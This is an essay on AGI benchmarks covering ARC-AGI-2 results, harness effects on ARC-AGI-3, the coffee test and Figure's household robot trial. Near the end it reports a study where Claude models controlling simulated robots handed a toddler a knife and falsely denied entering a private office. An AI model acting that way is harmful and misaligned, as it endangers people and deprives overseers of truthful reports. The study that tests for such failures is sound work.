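A year later the puzzles were close to solved. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set, and four teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same winning score. On 120 puzzles, that is equivalent to solving about 110, up from about 29, which is far too large a rise to be luck.

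Scores from other systems during the year fit this picture, but they come from different sets:

| Date | System | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24.03% |
| February 2026 | Land's solver, using commercial models | Semi-private | 72.9% |
| Mid-2026 | Imbue's solver, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public evaluation | 95.1% |
| December 2026 | Chen's system, contest winner | Private | 91.25% |

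The private scores are the best evidence, because nobody outside the foundation had seen those puzzles. The 95.1% score is the weakest evidence, because *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which quotes it, warns that models may have been trained on the public puzzles and that such results may not carry over to private ones. Land's solver also cost far more than NVARC's entry, at $38.99 per puzzle compared with about 20 cents.

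### How the winning systems worked

The method behind the 2024 and 2025 winners was *test-time training*. Ordinarily a neural network stops learning before anyone tests it. In test-time training, it goes on adjusting itself during the test, separately for each puzzle:

1. Developers first train a network on published puzzles and on large numbers of artificial ones.
2. When the network meets a hidden puzzle, the program turns the few example pairs into many, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping their colours.
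3. The network trains briefly on these, which tunes it to that puzzle's rule.
4. It produces several candidate answers, and the program submits the two that look most consistent.

The network thus learns something from each hidden puzzle, which is roughly what Chollet wanted the test to measure, but he wanted to rule out the heavy preparation in the first step. NVARC built on the 2024 winner's published code and added a great deal of artificial data. NVIDIA, where both members of the team worked, says they started from a model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small for a language model. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another competitor that went further, with a generator that produced more than 2.3 million puzzles from symmetries, paths across the grid and cellular automata (simple rules that update each cell according to its neighbours).

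By the end of 2025 a second method, which Chollet and colleagues call the *refinement loop*, was catching up. A system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses what went wrong to propose a better one. ARC puzzles suit this method very well because the system can check a proposed rule against the example pairs. If it writes the rule as a short program, it can run the program on the left-hand grids and see whether the output matches the right-hand ones. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

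One of the top-ranked 2026 systems combined a loop of this kind with a much larger model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes several agents that write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another that then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. All the agents run on an open language model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto the contest's four processors, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each. One submission also used a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

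### Small systems and narrow routes

Some systems have done surprisingly well on the puzzles without broad knowledge. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. Nobody would expect such a network to answer a letter or plan a meal, and it is less than a two-thousandth of the size of Frieder's model. Yet its score is higher than the one that won the 2025 contest, though it was measured on the semi-private set and the winning score on the private set.

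Results from earlier small networks support the same conclusion. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and it scored 44% and 7%, respectively. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, searching for the most compact description of the examples. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

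*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that searches for short programs without using a neural network. It generates candidate rules, keeps and varies those that describe the examples most compactly, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide where to look. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set (13.33%), for $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this is comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, but only the third-placed score was that low, and those scores came from a different set of puzzles.

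AlexNot and NVARC's system combined scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03%, but on the private set, so the difference only roughly indicates how much AlexNot added. Still, the higher combined score suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

The small systems show that a score of about a third on ARC-AGI-2 requires no general competence. That isn't enough to call the test narrow, because a score of 90% might still require it, and so far the accounts of scores above 70% involve large language models. A defender of the test could add that CompressARC and AlexNot have a little of the ability that Chollet's definition rewards, though in a very small domain, since they work out an unfamiliar rule from very little data. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to find equations that describe measurements from physics and business, so at least its method has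 some use outside grid puzzles. However, people had to make that adaptation, just as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue's methods.

### Progress in reasoning or mastery of a format?

The private puzzles rule out the simplest shortcuts, which is the best evidence that the 2026 scores reflect better reasoning. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't look up the answer, and a partly correct grid earns nothing. Frieder's system also relies on a general language model that writes and tests programs, which is how such models do much ordinary software work. With the same model and agent software, Frieder scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, which a system good only at coloured grids could hardly have done.

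However, the format has been public since 2019, and developers have had a thousand training puzzles, millions of artificial ones and the published code of previous winners. They have also had a strong motive, since Chen won roughly $450,000 in the 2026 contests. Goodhart's law suggests that scores would then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

Before the 2026 contest, Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC-AGI test, wrote that models could now "overfit" even a test with secret questions, if those questions resembled the public ones closely enough and the model had trained on plenty of public material. They asserted that this was already happening with both versions of ARC-AGI, whether by accident or on purpose.

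Their evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software presents the grids as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

This is good evidence that the format was familiar, but a solver who knows that 3 means green still has to find the rule. Chollet and colleagues say that they can't measure how much the familiarity helps. They were also about to launch a replacement test, which gave them some reason to stress the old one's faults. Researchers could test the effect of familiarity independently by changing how the puzzles look while keeping their rules, as some have done.

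Both explanations are probably partly right. The leading systems find rules that nobody has shown them, which stored answers can't explain. But they do it in a setting that their developers know extremely well and where each guess can be checked. Chollet and colleagues argue that the ability to check guesses is crucial. In their account, current AI can reliably automate a type of task if its training covered the relevant knowledge and the task gives a checkable signal of success.

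Everyday tasks often lack such a signal. A person deciding whether a saucepan will do in place of a kettle has no solved examples to test the idea against, and may have only one chance to get it right. A high ARC-AGI-2 score is therefore decent evidence that a system can work out rules when it can check its guesses, but weak evidence of everyday competence. Chollet similarly wrote, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that passing the original version shows that a system has more than memorised skill, but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

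### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Because any single test can be gamed, applying this standard means continually devising new ones, much like the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues proposed. Whenever systems master one version, the foundation looks for something else that they can't do. It now has to do this more often. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system scored above 85%, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two.

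The procedure also depends on which kinds of tasks the designers consider. All the versions so far are puzzles or games on a screen. Even if the foundation ran out of screen-based tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, a robot might still be unable to clear a table.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap" with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize's stated rationale is that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery.

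That claim has become harder to defend. In their discussion of the 2026 results, the organisers mention the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. They classify such work as exhaustively working through a problem that someone has already stated formally. Inventing the problem, or the idea that makes it worth stating, would be a different achievement.

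A test of invention will be difficult to run as a held-out test. ARC-AGI-2 can score a grid automatically by comparing it with the one correct answer, stored beforehand. If examiners already have the idea a system is supposed to invent, they are testing whether it can rediscover something. Otherwise, somebody must judge whether the system's answer is new and good, and the examiners will disagree about some answers.

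## Test conditions and what counts as the system under test

A language model can't play a game or book a flight without a harness to show it what is happening and carry out its actions. Its score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's test. Scores also depend on how much time and money the examiners allow.

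### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

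According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its yearly contest. Developers therefore have far less material to train on than they had with ARC-AGI-2.

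To calibrate the games, the foundation paid members of the public about $130 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco. Typically, about ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100% of the test is about the group as a whole. The data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that players finished a public game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

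### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that a system completes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. To score a system, the baseline is divided by the system's number of moves and the result is squared. If five people finish a level in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 70 moves, the baseline is 30. A system that takes 30 moves scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores (30 ÷ 40)², or 56%, and one that takes 60 scores 25%. A system that takes 20 would score 225%, but scores are capped at 115%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, which the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest used.

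A game's score is the average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. A system that finishes the first five of six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

The score counts only moves, so a system can reason for an hour or run a thousand lines of code between two moves without losing a point. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the system needs, much as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. The cap hides differences between the best systems, because a system reaches it with 7% fewer moves than the median person. *VISTA* (2026), which describes one of the harnesses that researchers have built for these games, also reports total moves to separate systems with the same score.

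### The same model with two harnesses

At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. The foundation tested them with what it now calls the *standard harness*, which gives every model the same short instruction: it is playing a game, its goal is to win, and its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. But the harness discards the model's private reasoning before each reply, and it drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold only about 42 screens.

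In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff looked at the model's games and found that it had to work out the game afresh at every move, because its earlier reasoning was not kept. They turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and *compaction* replaces old turns with a summary instead of dropping them. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

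OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation has since found score gaps in its own tests with a second harness, the *Provider Adapter*. This harness lets each model use the memory features its company designed for it, including retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness gives the model extra tools such as web search or a place to run code. The table shows the best scores from the foundation's tests, with the December figures as Faisal reports them.

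| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Comparing figures from different columns is misleading. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference that reflects both a new model and a new harness. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

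The amount of reasoning mattered much less than memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six reasoning-effort settings. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at the maximum setting. With the standard harness, it scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), possibly because, with private reasoning switched off, the model works things out in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

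### Which kind of memory matters

Losing old turns does little harm if the system can look the information up again. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested this with artificial tasks in which a model saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out of ten options. After the harness dropped the fact, the model succeeded every time if it could look the fact up, but in only 7.5% of cases if it could not, which is about what guessing would achieve. Much of what a player learns in an ARC-AGI-3 game cannot be looked up again. For example, the screen may show a lever, but the player has to remember what happened when it moved.

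Lencevicius also took the harness apart, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games:

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: notes, drops old turns | 9.2% |
| Notes, summarises old turns | 63.1% |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation to take notes | 36.3% |
| Adapter: summarises old turns, retains private reasoning | 71.8% |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap, without any access to the model's private reasoning. The evidence is thin, though, because Lencevicius chose games in which the gap was already known to be large and counted one run per game for each harness. In one game, two runs with the same harness scored 58% and 18%.

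The foundation's published scores also come from single runs. Averaging over 55 games reduces the effect of luck, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the difference between 98.4% and 99.9%.

### Does a bare harness hide ability?

The case for calling GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% a false fail is fairly strong. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so its customers would rarely use the version the foundation tested. The comparison with people also looks unfair. The foundation gave people and models the same information about the games, but people could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. A person who had to play from notes and the last few dozen screens would surely do worse too.

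ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The instruction does tell models that their replies will carry over. GPT-6 Astra made good use of this by inventing a shorthand in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do very well with only its own notes.

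So a low score with the standard harness does reveal a weakness, since a generally competent system should detect that it is about to lose information and write it down. But a low score can't show that the system is unable to learn the games, so the standard score is best treated as a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Can a harness supply the ability?

A harness can also supply the competence that the test is meant to measure. To show this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, and would do so with any model or with none.

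Less blatant help can be just as narrow. A team at Duke University built a harness with access to only three of the public games. In a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In yet another game, it scored 0% with or without it. These results suggest that transfer is unreliable. The foundation goes further and concludes that specially engineered harnesses don't transfer to unseen games, but two games can't establish that, and the 97.1% is a case of transfer, since the team hadn't seen that game.

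Models that improve their own harnesses have the same difficulty. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise the software they used to play some ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the revised software on other games. Of 18 final harnesses that were cheaper to run, only five raised the held-out score by more than five points. Some revisions improved results on the practice games but worsened them on the held-out ones.

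The hardest case to judge is AVO, an agent system that NVIDIA (2026) built around Claude Opus 5. It adds lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. In August 2026 it completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in the foundation's own test. NVIDIA calls AVO general-purpose. The company had earlier used it to speed up programs for graphics processors, and says it changed only the task-specific tools and the evaluation method for ARC-AGI-3.

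However, the 100% is for public games, which NVIDIA's engineers could study, and the 30% is for hidden ones. NVIDIA had little choice but to use the public games, because outside researchers generally can't get the hidden ones, as *Schema* (2026) notes. There is also no simple way to adjust for the difference. The foundation says in its technical report that the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy as of November describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. AVO's memory and tools probably help a great deal, given how much memory alone helped other models on the hidden games. But these figures don't show how much of the 70-point gain would remain on games that NVIDIA's engineers hadn't seen.

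### Limits on moves, time and money

A budget can also cause a false fail. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing a level that slowly would earn only 4%, which is true for that level. But a system stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, and in a six-level game levels 3 to 6 carry 18/21 of the weight. A system that was slow to understand the game but would have played the rest perfectly therefore loses most of its score.

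Time limits affect some harnesses more than others. In Lencevicius's experiment, the model took much longer per move with the standard harness than with the adapter, and two of the four standard runs hit the 12-hour limit.

The foundation's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All 12 of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that, between $17,332 and $49,791, so a strict cap would have ruled out all of its scores. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. A cost cap makes sense for judging whether a system is practical to use, but a model that is too expensive to test this year may be affordable next year.

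The yearly contest on Kaggle has stricter rules about computing and looser rules about harnesses. Entrants must run freely downloadable models offline, but they may build whatever they like around them. All three winners of the contest's second interim prize started from the same published harness, the Duck, which has the model keep a structured note of a game's rules, its goal and any open questions. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. That score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but a weaker model achieved it with more specialised help, so it is hard to say which score is better evidence of general competence.

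### Separating memory from help

In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for the test. He admits that companies will then use different settings, but thinks this is acceptable if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

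Examiners could apply the rule by asking four questions about each part of a harness:

1. Did it exist for other purposes, and can any customer use it?
2. Is it free of information about the tasks, including general advice on how to play games of this kind?
3. Does the system itself produce the notes, summaries and programs during the test, instead of receiving them from its developers?
4. Does it still help, without any changes, on tasks that its developers have never seen?

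Retained reasoning and compaction meet all four criteria, so the adapter scores look like fair evidence about the models. The harness that replays human moves meets none of them. AVO does reasonably well on the third, but its tools for ARC-AGI-3 make it doubtful that it meets the first two, and checking the fourth would require running it on hidden games.

A tool for running code can satisfy all four questions and still make the comparison with people unfair. In a separate experiment, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra such a tool, and the model wrote its own software for a maze game, including programs to find routes and predict the guards' patrols. Since the model wrote these programs while playing, it deserves credit for them, just as a person would. But the human testers had no computer to program and no notepad, so the foundation treats the results as those of a model with tools.

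The rule has a loophole, because outsiders can't see the part of a harness that runs on the company's servers. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use tools there without the examiners' knowledge. It also predicts that good ideas from outside harnesses will be built into the models over time, as step-by-step reasoning was. A company could build in help designed for the benchmark in the same way. The foundation tries to reduce this risk by testing mainly commercial models with large revenues, reasoning that paying customers will want them to be good at other things too.

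### What a report must disclose

Other researchers can interpret a score properly only if the report gives:

- the exact model and its reasoning setting;
- the version of the harness, its instructions to the model, and what it keeps, summarises or drops;
- any tools, including ones that the examiners switched off;
- which set of tasks the examiners used, and whether the developers of the model or the harness had seen them;
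- the limits on moves, time and money, and what the run actually cost;
- the number of runs, with the reasons for any repeats.

The handling of failed runs can decide the result. Lencevicius replaced one failed run after seeing how far it had got, and reports that this raised the share of the gap due to retained reasoning from 35% to 57%. Because he disclosed both figures, readers can see how much the finding depends on that choice.

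*RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, covers much of the list in a single table. The table gives the exact model name, harness version and reasoning setting for each of seven agents, and the accompanying text records that web search was off. Some agents have a range of harness versions because the software installed the latest release for each trial, and new releases came out during testing.

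## Household tasks in unfamiliar homes

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a new game each time, but always on the same grid and with the same few keys. In the coffee test, the task is always to make a cup of coffee, but the robot has to do it in a house it has never entered.

The idea comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Adams and colleagues cite the interview in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and describe the task as hard enough to serve as a Turing test for machines with bodies. They treat it as a special case of the "employment test" from AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wanted systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

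### The protocol

The test goes like this:

1. Examiners leave the robot at the door of a typical house or flat. It has to find the bell, or knock.
2. When the householder answers, the robot explains why it has come, and it enters once the householder invites it in.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and whatever equipment the household uses.
4. It makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.

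The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes must, for example to find out whether the householder takes milk. Nobody may help it physically.

Robotics researchers usually define a problem before they give it to a robot. Here the robot has to notice the problems for itself, including:

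- whether it has come to the wrong door, nobody is in, or the householder doesn't want it there;
- what the householder means by pointing down a corridor or saying that the coffee is "in that cabinet over there";
- how to reach the kitchen without bumping into people, furniture or pets;
- which of the objects on the counter makes coffee, and how it works;
- how to pour from a pot it has never held into a cup it has never seen;
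- what to do if a part is missing. A drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.

Adams and colleagues had in mind a ten-year-old with a week's practice, who would handle all of these easily. The hard part for a robot is using all the necessary abilities together, each at the right moment.

### Can a narrow robot pass?

Adams and colleagues say that the coffee-making test would be extremely difficult to game. A developer could build in a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but the robot's movements would also have to suit the machine, the coffee container and the space on the counter. With 30 kinds of machine, 20 kinds of container and 10 counter layouts, for example, the developer would have to program 6,000 combinations. Adams and colleagues conclude that the only reasonably economical approach is to build general learning skills. The resulting robot could also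 learn any similar chore.

Goertzel and Wigmore put the coffee test first in their list of disputed tests, each of which "a significant percentage" of AGI researchers thought a purpose-built system could probably pass. Their conjecture of tricky cognitive synergy would predict this. Goertzel also co-wrote the paper that proposed the test, so the test's supporters and skeptics weren't entirely separate groups.

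The protocol has two loopholes. It sets no limit on questions, so a robot could ask where the coffee is, which button to press and when to stop pouring, until the householder was providing most of the know-how. It also doesn't address someone secretly steering the robot remotely. Examiners could easily close both by counting the questions and banning remote control.

A more serious difficulty is that the economic argument compares only two methods, programming every movement by hand and building a general learner, and leaves out training a narrow system by machine learning. A company could avoid programming the task 6,000 times by recording people making coffee in thousands of kitchens and training one network on the recordings. The network might learn what varies between kitchens well enough to make coffee in most new ones, and still be unable to peel a potato.

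The dispute depends on how much more data and engineering a robot needs for its next chore, since both sides can accept that some robot will eventually pass the coffee test. Suppose a robot needed 10,000 hours of recordings to learn to make coffee. The sceptics were right about the test if it needs another 10,000 to learn ironing, whereas Adams and colleagues were right if it can learn from a householder's demonstration in an afternoon. A figure in between, such as 3,000 hours, would mean that only some of what the robot learned from making coffee was general. Developers would have to publish how much data and engineering each chore needed, because this can't be worked out from a success rate alone.

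### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

People have long predicted household robots. In 1983, a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collect these and many similar forecasts in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, though they think the evidence is now stronger.

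Household tasks in unfamiliar homes are difficult less because they require dexterity than because homes and the objects in them vary. Robots could already fold laundry and perform acrobatics when the company Physical Intelligence introduced a new robot model in *π0.5* (2025). The company called generalisation the biggest challenge, meaning doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the company Figure, handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW plant. Because the setting in a factory hardly changes, this is weak evidence of how the robot would manage in an unfamiliar home.

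In September 2026, Figure tested its newer robot, Figure 03, in 30 unfamiliar homes that it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the robot worked "without any new training" and posted four hours of video. The robot, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, attempted three chores. The table gives the results from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's own write-up. *Pretraining* here means training on a large collection of recorded human activity before any training on the chores.

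| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| **All three** | | **237 of 420 (56%)** | **35 of 420 (8%)** |

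Figure took several precautions against false passes. It collected no data in the 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data it used to teach the chores; an AI model checked this, and people then reviewed the check. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding in no fixed pattern, and the robot worked with whatever sofa, bed or table the home had. Figure gave no partial credit and set time limits, such as three minutes per towel. If somebody had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the evaluation was blind and that nobody operated the robot remotely. However, Figure ran the test itself, on its own product.

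The three chores were fixed beforehand. Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the same pretrained model for each chore, using data from other places. Only the homes and objects were new. Figure calls the result "zero-shot", though that term often means doing a task without any training on it. PyTorchKR rightly warns against concluding that a single finished model did all three chores.

The trial was also easier than the coffee test because the robot didn't have to explain itself to a householder or search cupboards for a stranger's belongings. Figure's staff had brought the objects and set them out. In one demonstration video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a person hands the robot the basket, which the coffee test would forbid. The robot did show some persistence in that video, trying again from a different angle when it failed to pick up the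 last object.

#### How good is 56%?

The all-or-nothing rule makes the robot look worse at individual movements than it was. If it had the same chance with every toy and the attempts were independent, a 40% chance of collecting all of about 14 toys would mean a 94% chance with each one. The version without pretraining would have had about an 81% chance per toy, so a moderate improvement on each toy would have been enough to raise the success rate from 5% to 40%. The rule is still sensible, because a householder who has to follow the robot around to pick up the last toy hasn't saved much effort.

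Pretraining made a larger difference with towels. On the same assumptions, it raised the chance of success per towel from 54% to 89%. But the robot was slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in the video that 智东西 describes.

#### What the trial adds to the dispute

The two columns compare versions of the robot with the same design and the same training on the chores, so the difference in results comes from the pretraining. The version trained only on the chores nearly always failed in a new home, while the version also pretrained on a broad range of human activity succeeded more often than not. This supports Adams and colleagues, who expected general learning to be the efficient approach.

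The experiment isn't decisive, because Figure gave both versions, with and without pretraining, the same amount of chore data. A company that wanted a robot that only folds towels could collect ten or a hundred times as much, and the experiment can't show how well that would work.

The pretraining data may also have included a lot of practice at the chores. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, no test chore made up more than 1.90% of the data. But Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. At that rate, 1.90% is about 960 hours for every day of collection, or about six months of full-time work for one person.

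Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore-specific data as its predecessor, Helix 02, to reach a similar success rate. Helix 02 had also trained in the place where it would work, so the newer model did a harder job with less data. This is progress towards a robot that can learn any chore, but each chore still needs its own data and its own round of training, whereas a child who can fold towels doesn't need to be taught again to fold a blanket.

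Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of the human recordings, up to eight times the smallest amount. Their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell so regularly that the company could forecast the largest model's error almost exactly before training it. If this continues, broad training will become more worthwhile compared with collecting data for one chore at a time. But a model that predicts movements well may still fail to finish chores, and 腾讯科技 reports that Figure does not consider the general-purpose humanoid a solved problem.

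For now, Helix 2.5 falls between the two predictions. Most of its ability came from broad experience, as Adams and colleagues expected, but the result was three specialists. A robot with a fourth specialist for coffee might pass the coffee test in many homes without being able to do a fifth chore. The sceptics would then be right about the test, even if they were wrong about how somebody would build the robot.

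### General-purpose models in control of a robot

Another way to build a household robot is to have a general-purpose model control it. Leading AI models already know a lot about kitchens from text and images, and they weren't designed for a particular chore. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call these models' success with robots in the past year perhaps the most surprising development in the field. One of their examples is work in which OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than the best models designed for robots. If this result also held for household chores, it would be stronger evidence for Adams and colleagues than Helix 2.5 is, because a general-purpose model can already do many other things.

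But a model that can describe the right thing to do may not do it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and on its fellowship programme, tested this in December 2026. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in simulations where the models controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

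The experiments were designed to bring out failures, so real robots shouldn't be expected to hand out knives three times in ten. The simulated rooms may also have been harder or easier to interpret than real ones. But the gap between what models wrote and what they did in the simulated rooms seems likely to carry over to real homes. An examiner who asked a model in writing whether toddlers should have knives would get the right answer but learn very little about what the model would do in a room with a toddler. A written test of household competence could therefore pass models that would fail in practice, however many questions it contained.

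In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Misreading the room can't fully explain these denials, since the model at least suspected the truth. False reports like these matter in household trials because there may be no one else in the kitchen to see what the robot did. Examiners should therefore check a robot's claims, such as having rinsed the pot, against the video.

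The coffee test also needs a rule about harm. Adams and colleagues list avoiding collisions among the subtasks, but a robot could make good coffee and still leave the kettle's cord hanging within a child's reach. Figure's rule that any safety intervention is a failure would be a good start, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, so examiners would also need to check the kitchen afterwards.

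### An unannounced chore

Suppose the robot has served the coffee, and the householder takes out a slip of paper and reads aloud, "Please water the plants on the landing, but not the cactus." Neither the robot nor its developers knew about this task in advance.

An unannounced chore is a different sort of surprise from an unfamiliar kitchen. When only the kitchen changes, developers know what the robot will have to do and can spend years preparing for it. They know there will be mugs, just not where. With an unannounced chore, they don't know which objects will matter, what the finished job should look like or which mistakes would spoil it. Recordings of 10,000 kitchens are excellent preparation for another kitchen, but they don't show the robot how to do a chore involving a cactus.

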